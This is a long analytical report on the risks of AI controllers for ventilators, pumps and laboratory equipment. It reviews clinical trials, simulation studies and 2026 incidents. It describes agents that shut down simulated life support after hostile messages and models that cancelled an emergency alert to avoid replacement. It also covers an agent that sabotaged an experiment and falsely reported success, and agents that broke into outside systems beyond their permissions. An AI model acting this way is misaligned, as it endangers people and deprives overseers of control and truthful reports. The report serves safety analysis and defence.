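The program can also overrate treatments that doctors rarely chose, because it has few patients to judge them by. If doctors gave an extreme dose to only two patients in a certain state and both survived, the estimated value of that dose is 100, the maximum. Yet if the true survival rate were 60%, both patients would still survive 36% of the time. Since the program looks for the highest value, it tends to pick treatments whose few patients survived by luck. The AI Clinician's developers therefore excluded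 choices that doctors had made only a few times. This makes the recommendations safer, but the program can't recommend the unusual treatments that an unusual patient may need.

The third difficulty is finding patients whose whole course of treatment matches what the program would have done. Researchers give these patients the most weight when estimating how patients would fare under the program. With one decision every four hours, there are 18 decisions in 72 hours. If doctors agree with the program on 80% of them, independently each time, only 1.8% of patients match it throughout, or about 300 out of 17,000. If they agree on half, only 1 in 262,000 patients match, so a database of 17,000 would probably contain none. Past records therefore contain the least evidence about programs that differ most from doctors, which are the most interesting to test.

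Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which warns about these problems. The paper advises readers to ask whether the data include everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients the estimate really depends on.

### From records to patients

In a later study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide only when to add a second drug, vasopressin, to norepinephrine. They trained the program on about 3,600 patients and tested it on records of about 10,000 others. The program would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. Treatment that matched its rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital.

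The treatment of far more patients matches the program's recommendations when it makes a single yes-or-no decision than when it chooses among 25 options in every block. However, the doctors who started vasopressin early may have differed from the others in many unrecorded ways, as may their patients. Only a randomised trial of the rule could show whether the rule or these differences explain the patients' outcomes.

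Tests of learned control in living people have been small and closely supervised. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* describes a test by Moore and colleagues in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning gave propofol to healthy volunteers, and reports that it was more accurate and stable than a conventional technique. The study shows that a learned controller can work under good conditions, but because the volunteers were healthy, it did not test how the controller handles bleeding or sepsis.

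*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a learned system for insulin dosing in 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Average glucose fell and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients, the true risk of severe hypoglycaemia could still be as high as one in six.

Learned software that only advises has had larger trials, with mixed results. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a commercial program that warns anaesthetists when blood pressure is about to fall. *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* notes that a small trial suggested it reduced low blood pressure and a larger one did not. Even an accurate warning helps only if the anaesthetist acts on it and the treatment works.

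All six trials in Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues' 2026 review of blood-pressure control used hand-written control methods. None of the trials discussed here let a language model set a device. Therefore, the good results of conventional controllers do not show how often an AI agent in charge of a ventilator or pump would issue dangerous commands.

### A fatal fault once in 10,000 treatments

Suppose an automatic controller has a fault that kills one patient in every 10,000 it treats. The table shows, for the trials above, the chance that the fault would kill at least one patient. These figures come from the formula behind the rule of three and count each patient as one treatment. The figures for anaesthesia and for the 62 ventilation trials assume that half the patients had automatic control.

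| Trials | Patients under automatic control | Chance of at least one death from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, six trials | 106 | 1% |
| Insulin in young people, 11 trials | 524 | 5% |
| ACTiVE | 602 | 6% |
| Anaesthesia, 17 trials | About 950 | 9% |
| Ventilation, 62 trials | About 2,500 | 22% |

Every figure except ACTiVE's is generous, because the meta-analyses combine different devices and a fault in one may not exist in the others. About 30,000 patients would have to be on the same system to give a 95% chance of seeing even one such death.

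Someone also has to recognise what caused a death. More than a third of the patients in ACTiVE died within 28 days, so one extra death among more than 200 would be hard to notice. The death rate was 0.7 percentage points higher with automatic control, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.8 points lower to 6.2 points higher. That range runs from 480 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients to 620 more. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 370 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fault that adds one death per 10,000.

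The problem is smaller for treatments that patients nearly always survive. If a healthy 50-year-old died during a colonoscopy under automatic sedation, doctors would investigate at once.

Investigators could also learn more from events that harm nobody. If they recorded every dangerous command, lost signal and manual override, they could find faults long before those faults killed anyone. Felippe and colleagues write that blood-pressure studies often underreport such failures, and they want future studies to report the number of overrides and the reasons for them. Even complete records could miss rare faults, because the faults may not occur during a trial. Patients in the automatic group of ACTiVE probably spent only a few thousand days on the ventilator in total, so a controller that gave one dangerous command per 10,000 patient-days might well have given none.

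### Deaths that automation might prevent

A small risk from automation could be worth accepting if manual control causes more deaths. The FDA says the potential benefits of closed-loop devices include fewer human errors and less risk of over- or underdosing, but it gives no figures.

People make many errors in intensive care. *The Critical Care Safety Study* (Rothschild, Landrigan and colleagues, 2005) observed 391 patients in two units of an American hospital for 1,490 patient-days and counted 54 preventable injuries, or 36 per 1,000 patient-days. A better controller could not have prevented all of these, since many intensive-care errors involve the wrong drug, a missed diagnosis or an infected catheter.

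Manual control also often misses its targets. According to Felippe and colleagues, observational data show that patients on norepinephrine spend about half of their treatment time outside the intended blood-pressure range. In studies that used a sensor inside an artery, patients had low blood pressure less than 2% of the time under automatic control and 12 to 26% of the time under manual control.

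An automatic ventilator also needs less attention. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* reports a trial of 24 patients with severe lung injury, in which the median number of manual adjustments over 48 hours was 2 with the automatic mode and 17 without it. Nurses could spend the saved time on other patients, which might prevent deaths that a ventilator trial would not count. They might also check on the ventilated patient less often and miss a slipped sensor.

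Evidence that better control reduces deaths is missing. Low blood pressure is associated with organ damage and death, but the sickest patients also have the lowest pressure, so the illness may cause part of the association. The same problem misleads programs trained on old records.

Keeping glucose closer to a target can do harm if the target is wrong. In *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, the NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009) randomly assigned about 6,100 intensive-care patients to a strict or a looser glucose target. After 90 days, 27.5% of the strict group and 24.9% of the looser group had died. Staff controlled the insulin. An automatic controller that held the strict target perfectly might have been just as harmful, or it might have avoided the dangerous lows that strict control often caused. Doctors could not have determined which by measuring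 how long patients' glucose stayed in the target range.

However, even a small benefit would outweigh a rare fault. If automatic ventilation reduced deaths from 37.0% to 36.9%, it would save ten patients in every 10,000, ten times as many as the fault in the previous example would kill. Existing trials can neither confirm nor exclude a benefit of that size. Such a benefit is plausible in a unit with too few nurses, but less plausible in one where manual care is already as careful as it was in the ACTiVE trial.

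Where a good conventional controller exists, a learned controller or an AI agent should be compared with it rather than with manual care. Suppose a conventional controller would save ten patients in 10,000 and a learned one would save eleven. The learned controller's added benefit would be one life per 10,000 patients, and one additional fatal fault per 10,000 treatments would cancel it.

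## Simulations in which AI agents held lives in their hands

None of the clinical trials put a language model in charge of a device, so the closest evidence about a runaway agent comes from simulations. Researchers give an agent control of simulated equipment, set up an emergency in which people could die, and record the commands the agent sends. They can repeat the test hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

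### Four people in a lunar habitat

In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), Josef Habdank of DXC Technology, an IT services company, put AI agents in charge of life support in a simulated Moon base. Habdank released the paper in October as a preprint, before peer review.

The simulator is a modified version of BioSim, which grew out of research at NASA. The habitat has five compartments of 18,000 litres each and a crew of four, who cannot leave or rescue themselves. Two units remove carbon dioxide and a third generates oxygen. The agent can read every sensor and change the power of each unit, and its instructions are to keep the crew alive.

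Each episode begins with 24 simulated hours in which the equipment runs without the agent. The agent then works up to 24 shifts, called watches, which start four hours apart. The first six are routine. From the seventh onwards, the agent receives hostile messages from an outside party along with its normal data. The outsider cannot falsify a sensor or touch the equipment, so every change to the habitat results from the agent's own commands. If the agent switches off a unit, it still receives accurate readings of the worsening air and can switch the unit back on at any time.

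In 38 full-length episodes without hostile messages, no agent shut down life support, and one crew member died. That death may not have been the agent's fault, because the simulator gives each person a small random chance of dying even in good air. Of the 590 full-length episodes without a shutdown, including those with hostile messages, 19 had between one and three deaths and none lost the whole crew.

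This baseline is reassuring but rests on only 152 days of duty, four in each of the 38 episodes. By the rule of three, the agents could still shut down life support unprompted as often as about once every 50 days.

Habdank ran 893 episodes with 11 versions of Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and Grok (xAI). An automated technical review discarded 173 of them, for reasons such as incomplete runs, leaving 720. The main attack reached the agent in 288 of these episodes, and the agent cut the power to at least one of the three units in 90 of those. A variant of the attack led to 26 more shutdowns. Across both attacks, the whole crew died in 35 episodes, and some of the crew died after a shutdown in another 12.

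The table, calculated from Habdank's results, covers the main attack only.

| Model | Episodes | Shutdown at some point | Still shut down at the end | Whole crew dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 77 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 107 | 48 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-6 | 57 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models can't be compared fairly on these totals, because each faced a different mix of conditions. In the condition most favourable to the attacker, Grok 4.6 shut down life support in all 15 episodes, Grok 4.7 in all 6, GPT-5.6 in 32 of 33 and GPT-6 in 1 of 33.

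The models also differed in how often they reversed a shutdown. Grok agents did so in 1 of 36 episodes, and GPT-5.6 agents in 39 of 48. GPT-5.6 agents were more likely to restore the equipment when carbon dioxide was high. Some agents later switched it off again. One GPT-5.6 agent restored life support at one watch, cut it at the next and left it off until the end.

Restoring life support late can still save the crew of a habitat because the compartments hold a lot of air. In the most serious Claude Haiku 4.5 episode, both carbon dioxide units were off for seven watches, or about 28 hours. The agent restored one once the crew could no longer work, and nobody died. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator would die within minutes, before the next watch. So for an agent controlling a ventilator, the number of shutdowns would be a better guide to deaths than the number of crews lost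 in the habitat. A containment laboratory would allow more time than a ventilator to correct a mistake, since reversed airflow harms nobody until someone releases a microbe.

### How far the habitat results go

According to the development notes, Habdank tested about twenty attack scenarios, mainly against Grok, and chose for the experiments the ones that had most often produced a shutdown. The results therefore indicate what a persistent attacker might achieve and would greatly overstate the effect of a random hostile message.

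The same choice may make the newer models look safer than they are. Habdank tested GPT-6 with an attack that had worked on GPT-5.6, without adapting it. GPT-6 may be more resistant in general, or it may be just as vulnerable to an attack that nobody has written yet. Even for this attack, one shutdown in 33 episodes is statistically compatible with a true shutdown rate of about 15%.

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents run a simulated nuclear control room while hostile messages arrived. The plant lost a critical safety function in 37.5% of sessions when the attacking program wrote new messages in response to Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour, and in 8.7% when the researchers replayed a fixed set of recorded messages. The two sets of sessions differed in other ways too, so adapting the messages may explain only part of the gap.

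Habdank also tested whether agents protect human life more firmly than their other duties. In a comparison test, the attacker used similar messages to try to make the agent skip a harmless duplicate check. No model refused the lethal version significantly more often than the harmless one. In the condition most favourable to the attacker, GPT-5.6 complied more often with the lethal version. It left equipment shut down at the end of a watch in 13 of 17 episodes, but skipped the check in only 5 of 17.

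Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 70 comparisons, and Habdank made roughly 100. The gap is wider if the count includes shutdowns that the agent reversed within the same watch, and it then remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But a skipped check can't be reversed, so the two counts don't measure quite the same thing. Habdank calls the result an indication, not a demonstration. Models that refused both requests, such as Claude Sonnet 5, provide no evidence on the question.

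Small samples and a single author are further reasons for caution. A version of Grok 4.7 decided which episodes to discard, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Habdank found no sign of bias towards its own model family. It discarded no Grok 4.7 episodes, and restoring the discarded attack episodes would add only six shutdowns. The code and the records of the retained episodes are public, so other researchers can test these claims.

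The simulated habitat also lacks nearly all the safeguards that, on real equipment, would keep a wrong command from causing a death. It has no interlock outside the agent's control and no supervisor on Earth, and its crew cannot turn a unit back on. Habdank states that none of the results supports conclusions about real habitats.

In a real system, the rate of deaths from such an attack would be

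rate at which hostile messages reach the agent × chance that it obeys × chance that all other safeguards fail.

Habdank measured only the second factor and left out the other safeguards, which sets the third factor to one. Suppose, for illustration, that an effective hostile message reaches an agent in charge of a ventilator once in 100,000 patient-days, and that the agent obeys one time in three. If the remaining safeguards fail one time in 100, there is one death per 30 million patient-days. If the agent can disable those safeguards, there is one death per 300,000 patient-days. An attacker could also send the same message to every agent in a fleet, and the deaths would then happen at the same time.

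Based on the study, Habdank advises designers to decide outside the model which messages may change a life-critical duty, and to check each action when the agent takes it, as well as screening incoming text. This advice resembles the case for external guards on any AI controller.

### The executive in the server room

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested what agents do when an assigned goal, or their own continued operation, conflicts with somebody else's interests. The study involved no attacker. Salib (2025) describes it in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*.

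The researchers tested 16 models from several companies. Each worked as an email agent for a fictional firm, with tools for sending messages and running commands. The agent learned from the firm's emails that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room with falling oxygen. An automatic alert to the emergency services had to pass through the agent, which had permission to cancel alerts it judged unimportant.

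According to Salib, the models cancelled the alert in about 60% of runs on average. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that stopping the alert was severe but would prevent the replacement. Salib notes that such text may not reflect what produced the command.

The researchers built the scenarios to leave the agent few choices. For example, some of the emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Without those emails, many models would probably have tried persuasion first. The programmer Simon Willison called the server-room scenario "particularly contrived". That scenario also depended on the agent being able to cancel the only alarm that reached the emergency services. A hardwired alarm would have reached them whatever the agent did.

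*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such behaviour in the older Claude models. Their safety training was mostly conversations and hardly ever involved tools. When given an unfamiliar task with tools, the model seems to have treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters in its training text. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the instructions gave the AI a name other than Claude.

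If that is right, the dramatic server-room scenario caused part of the effect, and a ventilator's log of pressures and volumes might be less likely to trigger it. The habitat study is some evidence against relying on this, since its agents read mostly routine sensor data and still shut down life support, though only after hostile messages arrived.

### Later results with newer models

Newer Claude models do much better on at least the blackmail part of the original test. Anthropic's *teaching claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. This result does not establish what the newer models would do with the emergency alert.

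A perfect score can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can reduce misbehaviour on the test it resembles without reducing it on others, which makes the remaining problems harder to detect. They report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

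The system card for Haiku 4.5, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's test results, covers scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld the full results because the model often wrote that it was being tested. In Habdank's habitat, the same model shut down life support in five of ten episodes. Hostile messages are a different kind of pressure from a threat of replacement, but the contrast shows that a perfect score in one simulation may be a poor guide to behavior in another.

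*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent tests for other failures, in which agents could sabotage research, assist fraud, mislabel data or coach people to disclose secrets. In one scenario, an agent's manager had overruled its objection to an experiment in an AI laboratory. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did.

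Nobody's life was at stake in this scenario, but secret interference of this kind would be especially dangerous in a hospital or laboratory, because staff would have no chance to correct a setting if an agent changed it and then reported normal operation. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of how often such failures occur, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and tailored some of them to particular models. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so up to about 15% of the time in this scenario.

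### Agents in a control room and at a ventilator

The simulated nuclear control room of Lee and colleagues had some of the safeguards that the habitat lacked. Five agents with different roles ran the plant, and high-impact actions needed approval from a program standing in for a human supervisor. The simulator ended a session as soon as the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. This happened in 8.7 to 12.1% of the 149 recorded attack sessions, depending on the model. The approval step therefore did not stop every dangerous sequence of actions, although a human supervisor might do better or worse than a program with fixed rules.

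The four models, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly failed in different sessions. At least one failed in 50 sessions, but the four never all failed in the same session. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, at least one would have failed in about 55. The overlap is therefore close to what chance would produce, which suggests that a second model from another developer could be a useful check on the first. Lee and colleagues caution that an attacker could adapt to a panel of models and target the weakest one.

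Adding an AI agent to the team as a safety adviser did not reliably reduce failures. With the full set of guardrails and the plant running normally, the adviser cut GPT-5.4-mini's failures from 20.8% to 1.4% of sessions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, failures rose from 33.3% to 43.1%, a difference that chance could explain. The adviser used the same model as the rest of the team, and the Claude version approved many requests that the GPT version blocked. Such an adviser has no fixed probability of failure on demand that an engineer could use in a calculation.

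*VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the simulation closest to a hospital. It used a language model to choose ventilator settings for 100 virtual patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung injury. The model made a decision every half hour for 24 hours. The simulation included no attacker and no conflict of interests.

In severe cases, carbon dioxide often built up and made the patient's blood dangerously acidic. Hao and colleagues set the limit at a pH of 7.15. The violation rate was 37% when the model had only a few worked examples and 28% when it reasoned step by step. The rate fell to 8% in the researchers' own system, in which several copies of the model proposed settings from different points of view, another copy chose between them, and an auditor checked each stage.

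Some violations may not have been mistakes, since doctors sometimes accept acidic blood to avoid damaging the lungs with larger or faster breaths. The main results compare the language-model methods with one another, not with a doctor or a conventional ventilator mode, so they cannot show whether any method would be good enough for patients. All the methods ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do much better.

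The auditor's record gives a rough idea of how often plans went wrong. In severe cases, it intervened in 11.5% of plans and restored a safe plan in 94.2% of those interventions. At 48 decisions a day, that would leave about one faulty plan uncorrected every three patient-days. A later stage could still catch it, and many faults would do no harm. The earlier ventilator calculation assumed one dangerous command in 10,000 patient-days, and these results give no reason to think this system is nearly that reliable.

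When an AI controls a ventilator, Hao and colleagues would keep a person in charge and require physical limits, such as pressure valves, that override the software.

Some tests of medical robots stop before any simulated patient is harmed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gives a model a description of a patient's room and harmful instructions. Another language model then scores the reply and the planned actions from 1 to 5 against principles of medical ethics. The researchers checked 45 of the scores by hand. This measures whether a model goes along with a harmful request, but not whether an alarm, a nurse or the robot's own limits would prevent the injury.

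### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a simulation may not behave as it would in a hospital. Habdank tried to make the simulation harder to recognize by removing clues that early agents had noticed, such as placeholder crew names and two readings with the same time. After the corrections, agents stopped describing the habitat as a simulation in their reports. But in 54 of 72 episodes, Grok 4.7's recorded reasoning still described it that way before any hostile message arrived. Grok 4.6's did so in 11 of 140. GPT-5.6 returned no reasoning, so it is unclear whether suspicion explains why GPT-6 did so much better.

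It is unclear in which direction suspicion changes the results. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (2026) separates two cases. If a model concludes that the people and systems around it are not real, it may cause harm that it would otherwise avoid, and the test overstates the danger. If it concludes that somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave better than usual, and the test understates the danger. In that investigation, most models considered, in a majority of runs, whether the internet services they reached were simulated. Many wrote at one point that a service was real and at another that it was simulated, so a researcher can't simply sort the runs by whether the model believed the services were real.

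Salib argues that the server-room study probably understates the danger. When Anthropic prompted models to consider whether they were being tested, they misbehaved less in the runs where they suspected a test. This is relevant evidence, but those runs may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully the model reasoned.

The newer experiments show no consistent relationship between whether agents mentioned a simulation or test and whether they acted harmfully. In the condition most favourable to the attacker, all six Grok 4.7 agents cut life support, and five of them had called the habitat a simulation beforehand. In another condition, five of six had also called the habitat a simulation, but none cut life support. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did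 not.

An AI agent that suspects it is being tested may also cause real harm. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces a real break-in by AI agents, notes that the agents in the real incident had recognised that they were in an evaluation. In the reproduction, the model GLM 5.2 concluded that it was in an artificial test of its abilities and therefore tried methods beyond its assigned task. A hospital's agent could similarly mistake a real patient for part of an exercise.

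Researchers are looking for better ways to measure realism. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of 24 models, human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism, but people may miss clues that a model picks up. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares test records with records of real work. It measures how often models mention a test unprompted and how well they can tell the two kinds of records apart when asked. A model that cannot tell them apart is less likely to be behaving well only for the test.

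### Possibility and frequency

Defenders of these experiments reply that the tests are meant to show what an agent can do, not how often it will do it. This is a reasonable aim. Engineers likewise disconnect a ventilator's sensor on a test bench to see how the machine responds, though this doesn't measure how often sensors come loose. A contrived scenario can reveal a failure that designers should guard against, and one clear case is enough to do so.

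The reply supports a narrower conclusion than some headlines about the experiments suggest. The habitat study shows that several recent models can send a fatal command despite instructions to protect people, and in some cases leave it in force while people die. It does not show that the command would kill anyone if a hardwired safeguard were in place. Multiplying a figure such as 60% or 90 out of 288 by the number of ventilators in use would not give a valid estimate of deaths.

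A test of how often an agent gives dangerous commands would leave it undisturbed for long periods, include realistic faults and safeguards, and count every such command. To support the claim that shutdowns happen at most once per 10,000 days, the agent would have to run the habitat for 30,000 simulated days without one. That is about 7,500 episodes, eight times as many as Habdank ran in total. A large laboratory could probably manage that, but the result would apply only to that model, those instructions and that habitat.

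## When AI agents exceeded their permissions in real systems

In the simulations, researchers gave the agents control of life support, but in a real hospital or laboratory, a runaway agent might first have to gain access to a ventilator or exhaust fan that nobody had connected it to. Several times during 2026, AI agents entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission while being trained or tested by companies or a government institute.

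### What the agents reached

The most serious known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an independent investigation that counted about 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned channel.

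The agents broke into Hugging Face to get answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in were among those 198. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own report concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they probably had no permission to attack Hugging Face. The break-in continued for days and did not improve their scores.

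After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. It recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

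The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a reviewer to accept it, but the reviewer refused. AISI identified no real-world harm, but it writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

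The agents in all three of these cases had been assigned to break into computers, but the OpenAI agent in the Australian case had been assigned to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June, it could not get some of the information it was looking for from a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restrictions, opened non-public files and apparently wrote files to an internal server. The portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that hold individual claims, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

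There are probably more cases. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security or disrupted their services. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* adds that a notice does not mean the agents saw private information, and that a month of searching had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident. Google and Meta have also acknowledged incidents. Meta's model changed another company's internal systems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

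In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that talk of "rogue" AI obscures a simpler cause, which is that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. These are allegations, but the two explanations are compatible, since an agent can exceed its instructions because its operators left it a way to do so.

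### Why the counts are not a rate

AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, while Anthropic found break-ins in one run in 23,500. The rates differ mainly because the two organisations counted different things under different conditions. AISI used a single hard challenge, with internet access deliberately allowed and the developers' safety filters switched off. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Anthropic's figure counts only successful break-ins and covers a wide mix of tests. In many of those tests, the model may never have had a working connection.

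Neither figure can be multiplied by the number of agents in hospitals. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, makes the same point about AISI's result, since the agents were not ordinary commercial products. California's 80 incidents are even harder to use because the state doesn't give the number of tests.

### Hospitals and laboratories so far

News coverage up to mid-November 2026 appears to contain no case of a runaway agent reaching a ventilator, a drug pump or a laboratory's ventilation. The California lawsuit mentions hospitals only as a possible future target.

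The closest hospital cases involve patient information. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in 2024 an automatic note-taking tool joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there. The tool seems to have worked as designed, so this was a mistake about permissions rather than an agent out of control.

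An AI agent that already works inside a hospital has fewer barriers between it and medical equipment than one in a developer's test environment. Bettelheim cites a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, in which 28% of organisations were using AI agents and another 44% were testing them. Of the industry leaders surveyed, 72% said that staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security, and the published figures do not show how many of these agents could reach medical equipment. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that hospitals worry about agents that "go rogue", but mostly because the agents might expose patient records.

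The lack of a hospital case is only weak evidence of safety, because victims often don't notice a break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected theirs. OpenAI took 54 days to discover what had happened at the Medicare portal and another 30 to tell the Australian government. Staff would probably notice sooner if a ventilator's settings changed, but they might well record the change as an equipment fault.

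Records of such incidents may improve. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI developers that define a "control incident". Eurasia Review describes this as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or oversight without direction from an operator or attacker. That is close to what this report calls a runaway agent.

### From a hospital's network to a machine

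An agent would have to complete several steps to kill a patient through a device that nobody gave it.

| Step | Publicly known case involving an AI agent, outside simulations |
|---|---|
| Enter an organisation's systems without permission | Yes, several |
| Enter a health organisation's systems | Yes, the Medicare statistics portal |
| Change something there | Apparently, since the agent wrote files to a server |
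| Reach a network with medical devices or laboratory fans | None known |
| Send a command that the equipment obeys | None known |
| Get past hardwired limits and staff | None known |

The number of devices an outsider could reach is uncertain. In 2024, Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 14,000 addresses that exposed healthcare devices or data systems. Most belonged to servers for medical images or login pages for patient records, so the count is a poor measure of how many machines that deliver treatment are exposed. In 2022, the security company Palo Alto Networks examined data on more than 200,000 infusion pumps and found known security gaps in 75% of them. But those pumps were on hospital networks, so most intruders would first have had to get into the network.

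Building controls may be more exposed. Claroty, another security company, reported in 2025 that about half of the organisations it studied had building management equipment with an insecure internet connection and flaws that ransomware groups were known to use. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. All three companies sell security products or services, and none of these figures is specific to ventilators or high-containment laboratories.

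Network access to a medical device can be enough to control it. In 2015, the FDA advised hospitals to stop using the Symbiq infusion pump because someone with access to a hospital's network could change the dose it delivered. The FDA knew of no case of anyone doing this. Malicious software can also infect medical equipment without targeting it. WannaCry, a program that spread by itself around the world in 2017, infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment in England's National Health Service, about 1% of the total.

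Hospitals and laboratories can reduce this risk by putting such equipment on a separate network that accepts only a few kinds of traffic. An agent that got into the hospital's email would then face a second barrier. A data diode is stricter because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction, so pressure readings can leave the laboratory's network but commands can't enter it. Suppliers then can't repair or update the equipment remotely, so many operators prefer a barrier that allows controlled access.

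A barrier that can be bypassed has some chance of failing each time it is tested, and a large group of agents can test it many times. If a barrier stops 99 attempts in 100 and 700 agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 99.9%. The chance is lower for copies of the same model, because they tend to try the same things. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, so one success could help all of them.

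A remote agent cannot reach hardwired interlocks, filters, manual ventilation or a pump with no network connection. Some networked pumps require a nurse to confirm a new dose at the bedside. In 2009, a night guard at a medical building in Dallas tampered with the computer that controlled its heating and air conditioning, but he had physical access to the computer, which a remote agent would not have.

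An agent might persuade someone to act for it. The AISI agent tried to persuade a software reviewer, and a similar agent could send a building engineer a plausible request to lower the exhaust flow in a laboratory. Requiring engineers to confirm such requests by telephone, using a number they already have, would be a simple defence.

### Deaths after attacks on hospitals

Human criminals have attacked hospital computer systems for years, which gives some idea of how an intrusion can kill. In the best-known cases, the attack delayed the patient's treatment, and nobody took over a device.

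In September 2020, ransomware disabled about 30 servers at University Hospital Düsseldorf in Germany, and the hospital stopped admitting emergency patients. An ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to Wuppertal instead, about 30 kilometres away. Her treatment began roughly an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors considered a charge of negligent homicide but could not establish that the delay caused her death, because she was so ill that she would probably have died anyway. The ransom note was addressed to the university, so the attackers seem to have hit the hospital by mistake.

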